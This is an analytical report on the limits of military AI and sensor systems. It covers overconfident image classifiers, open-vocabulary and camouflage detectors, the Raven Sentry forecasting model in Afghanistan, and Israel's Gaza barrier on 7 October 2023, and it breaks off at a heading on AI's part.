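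Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted by Defense One, likewise attributes such failures to too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Military developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

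Poor data explains the low accuracy well, but it is a less complete explanation for the high confidence, which the unfamiliar view should have lowered. Simpson did not think the Air Force should stop working on automatic target detection. The test supports his view because it exposed the problem while the program was still experimental.

His figures are round, and he gave neither the number of images nor a definition of accuracy. Assume that a quarter of the program's reports were correct and that each carried a confidence of 90%. Then, for 100 reports,

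errors implied by the stated confidence = 100 · (1 − 0.90) = 10

errors actually made = 100 · (1 − 0.25) = 75

An officer who allows for ten mistakes gets seven and a half times as many.

Confident errors do more damage than uncertain ones because people and other software use the program's confidence to decide what to do next. Suppose a headquarters sends every report above 80% directly to the officers who plan strikes and has an analyst check the rest. All 100 reports go to the planners, although 75 are wrong. If the program had been no more accurate but had given the same reports a confidence of 25%, they would all have gone to the analyst.

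Overconfidence can also cancel out the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose the second sensor looks at the same spot and finds no missile, a result four times as likely when there is none as when there is one. If the two sensors err independently, fusion software should divide the odds of a missile by four. The correct 25% (odds of 1 to 3) then becomes 1 to 12, or about 8%. The stated 90% (9 to 1) becomes 9 to 4, or about 69%, so the software still rates a missile as more likely than not despite the second sensor's good evidence against it.

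Engineers can correct the confidence if they have labelled images taken from the new angle and the software can detect when to apply the correction. They have no such images for a disguise nobody has seen before.

### Newer models and hidden targets

Both tests are old, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the Marines' success did not show what AI could do in 2023. Developers now often start from a model pretrained on a huge number of captioned images, which cover far more than six days of a squad walking around. Some of these models, called open-vocabulary detectors, accept a text description and mark the parts of an image that match it, so an operator can search for a kind of object that nobody labelled for the purpose.

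This would help only partly against the Marines. A broadly trained model has presumably seen many cardboard boxes, but if the operator asks it to find people and the picture shows a closed box, the correct answer is that no person is visible. The operator could add boxes to the list, but would have to think of it first and would then get a report for every box the model detected.

A long list of categories can also make a detector find fewer objects. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five such detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. One of them, Grounding DINO, found 218 objects when it searched for all 80 categories at once. It found 3,409 when it was given only the categories present in each image, one at a time, but an operator in the field would not know in advance which categories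 an image contained. The best of the five, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false.

Tsourveloudis concludes that overlapping categories, such as "vehicle" and "small car", are the main obstacle. But Grounding DINO missed 96% of the objects even when it was given the right names, so the view from above seems at least as important. The models had learned mostly from ground-level photographs, which show features, such as a car's wheels, that can't be seen from directly overhead. The missile classifier may have failed for much the same reason, though its training was far narrower. No one had disguised the objects in these images, and the detectors had not been retrained on aerial images, a step a military developer would surely take.

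Retraining helps detectors find camouflaged objects, but only to a point. In *SDDF*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that a standard open-vocabulary detector did much worse on camouflaged objects than on ordinary images of the same categories. They then retrained a range of detectors on 40 categories of camouflaged objects and tested them on those and 47 new ones. The standard models scored between 22.6 and 53.4 in average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms across all thresholds. The team's own model scored 56.4. It scored 59.0 on large objects but only 34.4 on medium-sized ones, which suggests it may struggle in aerial surveillance, where a person may cover only a few pixels.

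*ViCo-SAM3* (2026) has since reported the best results so far on 3,770 test images in 61 categories absent from training, using a model that outlines camouflaged objects from a text description. The images are general photographs, however, and none of this work tests people hiding from a drone. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) found that models that answer questions about images struggle with a more artificial version of the task, picking out shapes in patterns of coloured dots like those in tests for colour blindness.

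Search-and-rescue research offers the nearest thing to a measurement of what a soldier gains by keeping still in drab clothing. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed people from a drone over a trail. With the drone 117 metres up, a standard small detector placed a walking person among its 16 strongest detections in up to 92% of frames. For a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, the share was between 0 and 7.5%. The study used one site and very few people, recorded the walking and motionless footage on different days, and tested much smaller models than the open-vocabulary detectors.

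Good scores on standard test images are weak evidence that a detector will work in a real search. Venkat and Anjali describe a detector that found 84% of people in such a test but produced no useful lead from 18,759 frames of the search for a missing woman. It missed members of the search team and marked bushes and rocks as people. The standard images also come from calm, clear, well-lit days, according to *AegisBench* (2026). In low light, the detection rate of all three detectors in that study fell to zero at every threshold. An intruder can therefore avoid detection by waiting for nightfall, unless the defender has a thermal camera.

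The best result for detecting hidden people in this literature comes from earlier research that Venkat and Anjali describe. The researchers combined thermal images from along a drone's path so that the foliage blurred out, and an ordinary small classifier then found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. The drone flew about 35 metres up at walking pace or slower, and the people had to keep still and be warmer than their surroundings. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) merges thermal and visible images to make partly hidden people stand out. The laser scanner in that study was too unreliable to detect objects through the leaves.

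No armed force appears to have published a test of broadly pretrained models on disguised or partly hidden people and vehicles. The civilian results could understate military performance, because armed forces may have better sensors and can retrain models on secret images. They could also overstate it, because soldiers choose their clothes, route and timing to avoid detection, unlike a lost hiker who wants to be found and happens to wear brown, and vehicle crews in Ukraine add paint and decoys.

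## Raven Sentry, a model that forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry had to predict which towns insurgents were about to attack, a different task from recognising people on camera, which the detector that the Marines fooled had to do. The American-led headquarters in Kabul developed the model in 2019 and 2020, and analysts there put its accuracy at about 70 percent. If that figure is right, insurgents who used little technology had habits regular enough for a model to learn.

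*Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) is an insider's account of the project. Spahr, an American colonel, was chief of staff to the intelligence branch of Resolute Support, NATO's mission in Afghanistan, until July 2020. He left before the system ran full-time, but he interviewed analysts who had worked on it.

### From attack templates to weekly warnings

As the United States withdrew troops, the headquarters lost informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts, and insurgents took advantage by attacking government centres. The intelligence staff wanted at least 48 hours' warning of attacks on district and provincial centres. They gathered a small team at the special operations headquarters, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped them hire commercial engineers. The team used only unclassified data because the engineers had no security clearances and the team wanted to share the results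 with Afghan partners.

The analysts started from what they knew about the enemy. One of them had built templates of typical attacks with Lester Grau of the Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. Some of the patterns dated to the 1980s war against Soviet forces, and in some cases modern insurgents had attacked the same places at the same time of year with identical weapons.

The team then searched press reports for past attacks on government centres. For each attack, analysts collected satellite images and social media posts from the preceding several weeks, covering nearby mosques, madrassas (religious schools), meeting places and routes. At first, the analysts and engineers prepared much of this material by hand. Because the team relied on press reports, the training data covered only attacks that targeted government centres and were large enough to make the news.

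Some of the indicators were background conditions that affected the estimated risk but did not show that anyone was preparing an attack. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (about 4°C), when it was not raining, and when less than 30 percent of the moon was illuminated. The moon is that dark on about 11 nights in each lunar month. More direct signs included movement along old infiltration routes, meetings of officials whom insurgents might target, and residents closing their markets early. After training on three databases of past attacks, the model monitored 17 commercial data sources and usually issued a warning only when several anomalies occurred together.

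Few of these signs depended on the enemy using a radio. Couriers like those in Millennium Challenge would have hidden the insurgents' orders, but not a closed market or a column of men on a known route.

Analysts turned the output into weekly reports that named a town and a period of increased risk. Spahr gives the example of a warning covering Jalalabad from 1 to 12 July. It also marked the one-kilometre squares where sensors had picked up unusual activity. Such a warning might predict 41 deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 55. Spahr does not report how often the actual number of deaths fell within these intervals.

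### What 70 percent accuracy could mean

The project's own analysts put the system's accuracy at "approximately 70 percent" in October 2020, the month it began running full-time. Spahr does not define a hit, give the number of false alarms or compare the result with any other method. The figure could be the share of warnings followed by an attack, the share of attacks preceded by a warning, or the share of all forecasts that were right, including those for weeks without an attack.

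These are very different achievements, and the difference depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assesses 1,000 town-weeks (one town for one week each) and that insurgents attack in 20 of them. It warns of 14 of the 20 attacks, a detection rate of 70 percent. It also raises false alarms in 98 of the 980 quiet town-weeks, or 10 percent. Of its 112 warnings, 14 are correct, or 12.5 percent. A system that never issued a warning would be correct for 980 of the 1,000 town-weeks, or 98 percent.

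In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, then

share of warnings that are correct = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

With the same d and f but attacks in 20 percent of town-weeks, the share rises from 12.5 to about 64 percent. It rises only because attacks are more common, without any improvement in the model, and the team tested Raven Sentry in five historically violent provinces.

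Long warning periods also make hits more likely by chance. *The End of Afghanistan's Spring Fighting Seasons* (Koven, 2017) counts 1,338 insurgent attacks across the country in 2016. If these were spread evenly over about 400 districts, each district would have 3.3 attacks a year, and a random 12-day period would contain at least one about 10 percent of the time. In a district five times as violent, the chance would be about 42 percent. If 70 percent of Raven Sentry's warnings came true, it probably did much better than chance, especially since only some of the attacks in Koven's count were on government centres. This comparison does not apply if the 70 percent means something else.

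The testing results are also hard to interpret. According to Spahr, the model "demonstrated sensitivity and alignment" to more than 41 attacks, in most cases with over 48 hours' warning. He does not say whether the engineers had kept these attacks out of the training data, or how many others the model missed. The warning time may also be less impressive than it sounds. If analysts announce a 12-day period on its first day and the attack comes at a random time within it, they will have given at least 48 hours' warning five times out of six.

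Academic forecasters usually report how a simple rule would have done on the same data. HydraNet, a model described in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), scored 0.447 in average precision for violence involving states, while a forecast of no change scored 0.28. The no-change forecast was slightly better on mean squared error. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), which describes a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, compared two simple rules on past years. From 2018 to 2020, predicting that last month's violence would continue beat predicting no deaths anywhere, but it did worse from 2021 to 2023, when new wars broke out.

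A natural comparison for Raven Sentry would have been an analyst with Grau's templates, a weather forecast and a lunar calendar. Without that comparison, no one can tell how much of the success came from the learned model and how much from people who had spent years studying the Taliban. The model could certainly search terabytes of images for faint signs, which a shrinking staff could not, and this may have been its main contribution.

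### Forced and chosen habits

Whether a forecast keeps working depends on why the enemy repeats himself. Some habits are forced, meaning he can break them only by accepting much more effort, serious losses or missed opportunities. These can remain useful to a forecaster even if the enemy knows about the model. Other habits are chosen, and he can easily drop them once he has a reason, so they may last only until he finds out about the model or they stop working for him.

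Weather seems the most likely factor to force a regular pattern on insurgent attacks. Carter and Veale (2013), in *Weather, Terrain and Warfare*, linked warm temperatures, poor visibility and wind to the deaths of coalition soldiers in combat. Bounadi (2018) found that warmer days made conflict in an Afghan district more likely, but that precipitation did not drive it. This does not necessarily contradict Raven Sentry's rain indicator, because Bounadi used monthly data, and rain could delay an attack by two days without changing the number of attacks in a month.

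The seasons also constrained the Taliban. Koven explains that snow cut off some remote areas for up to six months and that the poppy harvest occupied many of the men who otherwise fought for pay. Madrassas in Pakistan, which also gave military training, had their recess in spring. Together these produced a fighting season that began every spring. But in 2016 the seasonal pattern disappeared everywhere except Kabul and Jalalabad, even though the winters and poppy harvests continued. Koven attributes this to the Taliban having gained so much territory in 2015 that they needed fewer attacks. Seasonal constraints are therefore more useful for ruling attacks out than for predicting them, because fighters who are able to attack may still choose not to.

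The timing of rocket and mortar fire is the best evidence that insurgents chose some of their habits. *Rebel Capacity and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright, 2020) begins with a game in which a government can protect only some hours of the day. The rebels receive a signal of whether each hour is protected, which is correct with probability θ. If θ is ½, the signal is no better than chance, so they spread their attacks evenly. As θ rises towards 1, they concentrate their attacks on the hours that look unprotected, and their behaviour becomes easier to predict.

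They then examined American military records of 28,678 such attacks. Attacks clustered more in particular hours where the Taliban had earned more from opium. This link was about four and a half times as strong in districts where insurgents had been caught spying on troops and bases. Heavy losses and government surveillance of the rebels made the timing more random. The published version, *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (2024), also reports that attacks clustered in particular places.

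So the Taliban were often predictable because they knew where and when their opponents were weak, and they became less predictable when someone was watching them. The study is an imperfect guide to Raven Sentry, because the hour of a mortar attack is much easier to change than the preparations for an assault on a town, and the surveillance was not a forecasting model. Still, it suggests that a successful warning system could eliminate the patterns it relies on. If a warning leads the army to guard a weak point, insurgents have a reason to go elsewhere, even if they never learn that the warning came from a computer.

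The other indicators fall between the two extremes. Terrain limits the choice of infiltration routes, so changing them may be hard. Meeting in a house instead of a known mosque is easy. Keeping markets open is harder, because the insurgents would have to hide their plans from residents, who might then die in the attack. The similarities with the 1980s could reflect either the same mountains and seasons or the fact that no one had given insurgents a strong enough reason to abandon the old methods.

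### False signals and the analyst's job

Spahr does not suggest that the Taliban knew about Raven Sentry or claim that it faced deception. But he expects adversaries to "learn to trick AI systems and corrupt data inputs", often with simple methods. As precedents, he cites Iraqi insurgents who burned tyres to degrade the view from American aircraft and Vietnamese guerrillas who used tunnels to hide from observation overhead.

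Afghan insurgents had already adapted to other American technology. In *Insurgent Learning*, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) found that the rates at which roadside bombs exploded and caused casualties did not fall between 2006 and 2014, despite large American investments in protection. But a bomb-maker can quickly learn whether each device worked. A commander who finds a garrison waiting for him can't easily tell whether an informer, a drone or a closed market gave him away, so he would probably take longer to adapt to a forecasting model, unless he started to vary everything he did.

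He could also create false signals by sending men along an old infiltration route or spreading a rumour that closes a market. In the invented example above, doubling the false alarms from 98 to 196 would cut the share of correct warnings from 12.5 to 6.7 percent, and analysts might stop paying attention. Triggering false alarms would be harder because a warning required several anomalies. The team also found social media less useful than satellite images, which are harder to manipulate than a messaging group.

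Raven Sentry's designers left the decision to people. They compared its tuning to cancer screening, where doctors accept some false positives to miss fewer cases. They treated each warning as a raw report, which analysts used to decide where to look and then checked against classified images, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Spahr worried about automation bias, the excessive trust that grows with regular use. He cites experiments in which radiologists often made wrong diagnoses after an AI system gave them deliberately false recommendations. New analysts kept arriving in Kabul, and the team had to teach them the system's weaknesses.

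Checking Raven Sentry's warnings is sensible, but the withdrawal made it harder. The headquarters wanted the model because it was losing aircraft, informants and analysts, which could also have helped confirm the warnings. Human review can also fail when officers dismiss a correct warning, as happened in Israel before 7 October 2023.

### Ten months of operation

Raven Sentry ran full-time from October 2020 until the Afghan government fell in August 2021. Spahr reports no accuracy figure for this period, and measuring one would have been difficult because acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If troops reinforced a town after a warning and the insurgents called off their attack, a correct forecast would look like a false alarm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this effect, gives the example of a route recommended as fast that becomes congested because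 drivers take it.

The insurgents were also changing their behaviour. Clark (2021), in *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)*, writes that the last quarter of 2020 had more civilian casualties than the same quarter of any year since the United Nations began systematic reporting in 2009. Winter had usually been quieter. Small attacks and assassinations had risen sharply by October, and a model of large attacks on government centres would not have covered many of them.

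The biggest change came after President Biden announced in April 2021 that American forces would leave. In July, Clark wrote in *Menace, Negotiation, Attack* that the Taliban had taken almost 200 district centres since 1 May, most of them since mid-June. The low number of captures in earlier years had largely been the Taliban's choice, since according to Clark they could have tried to seize district centres en masse earlier but did not.

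Many centres also fell without an assault. In Khairkot, in Paktika province, soldiers handed over their vehicles and weapons, and the Taliban gave each of them 5,000 afghanis to go home. A resident told Clark's colleagues that he had not heard a single shot. The press reports used to train Raven Sentry described attacks, so the model had probably learned little about surrenders negotiated in advance. Spahr does not say whether the model gave any warning of the offensive.

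## The Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel reduced its troops along the Gaza Strip because it trusted a barrier equipped with sensors. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the barrier in more than a hundred places. Its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and kidnapped 251. Inquiries that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) released in 2025 show that human lookouts at the best-documented base saw the attackers before they had broken through the fence. This complicates commentators' early description of the day as a high-tech failure.

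### A barrier against tunnels

In the 2014 war, Hamas fighters entered Israel through tunnels. Two years later, Israel decided to replace its border fence with what officials called an anti-tunnel barrier, which it completed in December 2021. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* puts the cost at 3.5 billion shekels, about $1.1 billion at the time, mostly for the underground section.

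The underground part of the barrier was a wall of concrete and steel with sensors to detect digging. A metal fence stood above it, of a type that had been proven only against migrants on the Egyptian border. Sensors sent alerts about disturbances at the fence, and cameras sent pictures to control rooms, where female soldiers known as lookouts watched the screens. Remote-controlled machine guns let soldiers fire without going near the border. Three observation balloons were supposed to provide a second view, and vehicles patrolled the road. Radar tracked incoming rockets for Iron Dome, the system that shoots them down.

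Accounts of the barrier rarely specify which of these parts used machine learning. Reuters' *Hamas assault on Israel shows surprise still possible in AI era* (2023) reports that on 27 September, ten days before the attack, Israeli officials took the chair of NATO's military committee to the border to show him their AI and surveillance technology. The Conversation describes the border as a leading example of sensors and machine learning reducing the need for guards. Neither specifies which parts of the barrier used machine learning. A fence sensor can work without it by using a fixed threshold, and so can a remote-controlled gun if a person aims and fires it. Reuters also mentions drones with facial recognition, which relies on machine learning but is a different task from warning of a breach.

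The designers expected a small attack. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that the reference scenario came from the 2006 war in Lebanon, when Hezbollah fighters crossed a high fence with a ladder. Nobody had thought that an enemy would fly over the fence or break it with heavy machinery. The army says in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) that it built the barrier to control mass protests and stop small infiltrations. Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza front, assumed that at worst about 70 attackers would cross at two places, as Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

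The underground wall seems to have achieved its main purpose. Hamas used no tunnels in the assault, according to Israel National News. Ynet's *What we've learned* explains that after Israel built the wall, Raad Saad, a Hamas operations commander, devised a plan to invade above ground.

### The attack and the assumptions it broke

The attack began with rocket fire at 6:29 a.m. on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday. Over the next half-hour, about 1,400 rockets and mortar shells covered the advance of 1,175 fighters, according to Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, had put the barrage at about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes. Ynet's later figure is lower, but still about three times the previous one-day maximum of 470 given by Carchidi.

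The army regarded rockets as the main threat from Gaza and had trained its soldiers to take shelter from them. This left the ground undefended against anyone who advanced during a barrage. Soldiers had once responded to the code words "purple rain" by going to their fighting positions, because shelling might be the start of a ground assault. By 2023 the words had become little more than an air-raid warning, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. A video recorded at 6:30 shows infantrymen laughing in a bomb shelter, some still in their sleepwear.

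Meanwhile, drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled guns. The army counted 57 drones, and Israel Noticias, summarising several inquiries, reports that they disabled almost all the watchtowers on the border. The defenders had assumed that their equipment would work when needed. Commanders considered an air attack unlikely, although the guns were in plain view from Gaza. All three backup balloons had stopped working some weeks earlier, and the army had postponed repairs until after the holidays. Globes adds that Israel's drone-jamming equipment did not work that morning, for unknown reasons.

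Six paragliders carried fighters over the fence. Sensors that detect someone cutting or climbing a fence are useless against a person flying over it, as is an underground wall. A retired Marine colonel whom Carchidi cites noted that the paragliders stayed low and that air-defence systems are not optimised for slow, low-flying objects. At sea, the navy's worst case was one speedboat or two divers, but Hamas sent 38 men in seven boats. According to Israel Noticias, patrol boats destroyed two of the boats at sea, but 16 men got ashore and killed 17 people at Zikim beach.

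On land, fighters opened the fence with explosives, and bulldozers helped clear the way for trucks and motorcycles. The defenders had assumed that a few small groups would cross and that the fence would delay them. At Nahal Oz, a base 850 metres from the border, the first explosion at the main fence came at 6:33. According to *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025), an explosion at the secondary fence, the last obstacle before the base, followed about four minutes later. At 6:38 the Gaza Division, which defended the whole border, declared its highest infiltration alert. It still expected about 70 attackers, but now at four to eight places.

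The Jewish Chronicle reports that an investigation by the Gaza Division found 119 breaches, about twice the earlier estimate of 60. In its findings of February 2025, the army reported 114 breaches and about 5,500 attackers. These figures cover the whole day, during which people kept coming through openings that the first wave had made. They do not show how many breaches the lookouts faced at 6:35, but even the estimate of 60 was many times the number in the worst case.

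The last assumption was that soldiers who watched the border on screens were safe from the fighting. The Nahal Oz base had a control room for its part of the border, with protection against rockets and mortars but not against attackers on the ground. At 7:09 the lookouts began to abandon their positions as attackers reached the entrance. A fire later filled the rooms with smoke, and the army had provided one fire extinguisher. Shoval reports 15 deaths in the command post. In all, 53 soldiers died at the base, including 16 lookouts, and Hamas took ten people to Gaza. Fighters also besieged the headquarters of the Gaza Division, which by 9:23 could no longer control the battle.

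### What the lookouts saw

People have offered four main explanations for the defenders' collapse: Hamas destroyed the sensors, analysts missed or discounted the warning signs, Israel believed that Hamas did not want a war, and the barrier had too few soldiers behind it. All four can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The inquiry at Nahal Oz found that lookouts at that base, at least, reported the attack as it unfolded, although the most common explanation in the first weeks was that the sensors had been destroyed. The New York Times wrote of "vast blind spots", and Carchidi relayed reports that a loss of mobile signals and alarms had blinded the soldiers who monitored the border. At Nahal Oz, a lookout reported the first group of attackers at 6:31, before it had breached the fence. Another reported the explosion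 at 6:33, and a third reported a new breach and a large infiltration at 6:38. By 6:42 their commander, Captain Shir Eilat, had compiled a description of where the attackers and Israeli units were.

The difficulty was the time available. An alarm helps only if

w ≥ r

where w is the time between the alarm and the enemy's arrival, and r is the time the defenders need to get into position. About 65 attackers had reached Nahal Oz by 6:45, so w was roughly 14 minutes. The two tank crews at the base were not on standby, and they got into their tanks at 6:46, which makes r at least 15 minutes for them. Hamas had made the same calculation. It had watched Israeli drills, concluded that a tank would take 15 minutes to reach the base, and told its men to arrive sooner.

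Better cameras could have increased w only slightly, because the base was so close to Gaza. Crews who were awake and near their tanks could have reduced r without new technology. The crews also needed a suitable plan. After killing several attackers, they followed their drill and drove on towards the fence, while other attackers remained at the base.

This evidence comes from one base, which investigators knew more about than most places because cameras, including the attackers' own, had recorded nearly everything there. Lookouts elsewhere may have lost their video sooner. The damage to communications also mattered at Nahal Oz, where the lookouts tried to call for mortar fire on the breach from Pega, a neighbouring outpost, but communication problems and fighting at Pega prevented it.

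Higher headquarters knew much less. According to Ynet, it was aware of only 55% of the incidents under way at 8:29 and 61% at 10:00. Destroyed sensors presumably contributed, but so did the deaths of local commanders and the siege of the division's headquarters. The percentages come from a review of the army's Operations Directorate and may be unreliable. Israel National News reports that the army later disqualified the first version of that investigation and awaited a new one.

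### Signs that commanders saw during the night

In its February 2025 findings, the army said that no one had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". But it also acknowledged at least ten warning signs in the previous two years, along with indications the night before the attack of rocket launches and of militants disappearing into tunnels. In November 2025 a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general who had led Southern Command, reviewed the army's inquiries and concluded that units had accumulated high-quality information before the attack, according to Israel National News. The army's denial therefore makes sense only if "sign" means something that an analyst recognised as the start of an invasion.

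The discussions that night support the committee. According to Israel Hayom (2025), a career officer passed on a report of unusual activity among Hamas's drones, but others did not recognise this activity as a prelude to an attack. At about 3:30 a.m., Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, presented senior officials with three possibilities, including a surprise operation with an emphasis on a raid. Commanders considered sending drones to look, but did not. They decided to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, partly to avoid provoking Hamas.

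They also wanted to protect their intelligence sources, so they did not warn the battalions on the border. A fence sensor near Nahal Oz raised an alert shortly after 4:00. The soldiers delayed a morning patrol as a precaution, but investigators later judged that the alert was probably unrelated to the attack.

Giora Eiland, a former head of the army's planning division, told Globes that the commanders had asked too narrow a question. They estimated how likely an attack was, when they should also have considered how terrible it would be and how little it would cost to prepare. His argument amounts to a simple rule. If p is the probability of an attack, L the loss that preparation would prevent, and C the cost of preparing, one should prepare whenever

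p · L > C

If preparation takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile at any probability of attack above 0.1%. Eiland gave 10% as an example of a probability that officers might dismiss as low, and suggested waking the troops at 4:00 and keeping a drone in the air for a few hours.

The commanders could answer that C included more than lost sleep. A visible alert might have exposed a source the army would need for years, and an army that reacts to every ambiguous sign soon stops taking alerts seriously. But these objections do not apply to every precaution. Until a decade or two earlier, every soldier in a border area got up before dawn and prepared to defend the position, a routine that revealed nothing about the army's sources. By 2023 only command posts, standby platoons and the sector patrol still did this, and one small unit at Nahal Oz slept through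 it.

Some information never reached an analyst. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Guard down* cites reporting that Hamas avoided discussing its plans by telephone and coordinated the attack with hand-held radios, which Israel's signals-intelligence unit had stopped monitoring. Van Riper's couriers in Millennium Challenge exploited a similar gap in surveillance, but Israel had created this one by its own choice.

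### A captured plan and a fixed belief

Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a mass ground attack in 2022 and called it "Jericho Wall". At a classified meeting that July, Finkelman, then head of the operations division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out. He also warned that Hamas might disguise an attack as an exercise. According to an earlier report that Zitun cites, Finkelman himself took Hamas's activity for an exercise at 3:00 on 7 October. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff and a former head of military intelligence, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began.

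Most officials believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting a large war. DW reports that after the brief war of May 2021, the army was convinced that it had destroyed much of Hamas's tunnel network and that the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum. Hamas encouraged this confidence by avoiding major clashes and appearing to negotiate for economic benefits. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel into thinking it*, the army's investigators found no serious attempt to question the belief.

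The expectation that Hamas would attack through tunnels lasted even longer. During the night, Halevi asked for the border to be checked for tunnels. After the attack had begun, he first asked the commander of the Gaza Division whether there was a tunnel. At 7:55 the first fighter jet strike hit a Hamas tunnel, while attackers were driving through the fence. The army had information about an above-ground invasion, but in many ways it still reacted as if it were facing the tunnel attacks of 2014.

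The belief that an attack was unlikely made each ambiguous sign look harmless and gave Israel a reason to station its soldiers elsewhere. But the investigators of Nahal Oz blamed that base's fall on neglect of basic military practice, not on the belief. The local brigade had considered raids by two or three companies of Hamas's elite force, and a drill four months earlier had included a raid on Pega, but no one had practised defending Nahal Oz. Even an officer who thought an attack unlikely could have put a machine gun in a watchtower instead of locking it in a storeroom.

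Some of the lookouts at Nahal Oz had also warned of the threat before the war. Their warnings are an important part of the public debate, but the inquiry into the base did not examine them or how commanders responded. Ynet called for a separate investigation in its account of the inquiry. Until there is one, the warnings are good evidence that people on the border were worried, but it is harder to know exactly what they predicted, how often they had raised similar concerns, or who dismissed them.

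### How many soldiers stood behind it

Israel had 671 soldiers in 14 companies on the Gaza border that morning, according to Ynet, while Israel Noticias gives 767. The border is 59 kilometres long, so there were 11 to 13 soldiers per kilometre. By Ynet's count, the defenders would have outnumbered 70 attackers by nearly ten to one, but the first 1,175 attackers outnumbered them by almost two to one and could decide where to concentrate.

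The first review of the Operations Directorate called this deployment reasonable, since nobody considered a large invasion realistic. That is a fair defence of the officers who carried out the plan, but it places the fault in the scenario, which itself depended on the barrier. The army's inquiry into its assumptions found that overconfidence in the fence had led it to reduce its troops on the border, so the technology contributed to the shortage without any component malfunctioning.

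The Nahal Oz base was thinly defended. On weekends the army sent about half of a base's combat soldiers home. Of the 162 people at Nahal Oz on the morning of 7 October, 81 were combat soldiers and 91 carried weapons. One sentry guarded the gate, a few others guarded internal areas, and a standby team of four was responsible for protecting the whole base.

More soldiers would probably have saved many lives, but at Netiv HaAsara, a village near the fence, the army outnumbered the attackers and did not use that advantage in time. Three attackers who had come by air killed 17 civilians there, although 37 soldiers and a trained local emergency squad were present. Ynet's *37 soldiers didn’t stop 3 terrorists from killing 17 civilians* reports that investigators blamed gaps in intelligence, failures of command and hesitation.

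### High-tech failure or mistaken concept

Carchidi disputes the phrase "high-tech failure". He sees no sign that out-of-distribution data made a learned system perform much worse on 7 October. Hamas shot cameras, bombed towers, jammed communications and fired more rockets than Iron Dome could handle. In his view, these methods bypassed the technology, whose core functions still worked, and people were wrong to expect it to do more than it could.

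Carchidi is right about the kind of failure, since a camera destroyed by a grenade has not misclassified anything and retraining would not have saved it. But his claim that the technology performed its functions is too generous. The balloons were broken before the attack, the drone jammers did not work during it, and a surveillance network that inexpensive drones can blind within minutes has a design fault. Carchidi mentions the lack of backup systems but treats it as a planning failure, though an engineer might reasonably consider backup part of the technology.

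Remote surveillance has a particular weakness here. Cameras spread along a border are hard to destroy all at once, but they send their pictures to one room. Let s be the probability that an attack disables a given camera, n the number of cameras, and q the probability that the attackers take the control room. If these events are independent, the probability of losing every picture is

q + (1 − q) · sⁿ

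With 20 cameras and an even chance of losing each, the chance of losing them all, sⁿ, is about one in a million. If there is also a 30% chance of losing the control room, the total chance of losing coverage is just over 30%, and adding cameras cannot bring it below 30%. The control room is a shared cause of failure, like a disguise that works on every look. Hamas knew where the command post at Nahal Oz was. It had watched the base from drones and from a Gaza neighbourhood overlooking it, and soldiers had posted hundreds of pictures from inside on social media. Diagrams that Israel later captured from the attackers also showed the generators and security cameras.

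Information was also concentrated higher up, at the division's headquarters. When attackers besieged it, the commanders above lost much of their information, and the army took a long time to understand that the division had collapsed. A second control room farther from the border, with its own link to the cameras, might have kept receiving some of the pictures. It would not have protected the lookouts in the first room, who needed guards and a way out.

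People who blame reliance on technology usually mean this wider dependence. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* reports that Colonel Yehuda Vach wrote in an army journal in 2019 that the fence "creates an illusion". Eviatar Matania, who founded Israel's national cyber directorate, told Globes that some senior officers regard such systems as black boxes and do not always understand their weaknesses. Carchidi agrees that overreliance played a significant role, so the dispute is partly about wording.

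The army concluded that a border fence needs adequate surveillance, firepower and personnel, and is of little use if any one of them is missing. On 7 October all three were deficient. The lookouts at Nahal Oz provided surveillance for the first half-hour, but the soldiers who should have acted on their reports were few and unprepared, and their heavier weapons were in storage.

### The part played by AI

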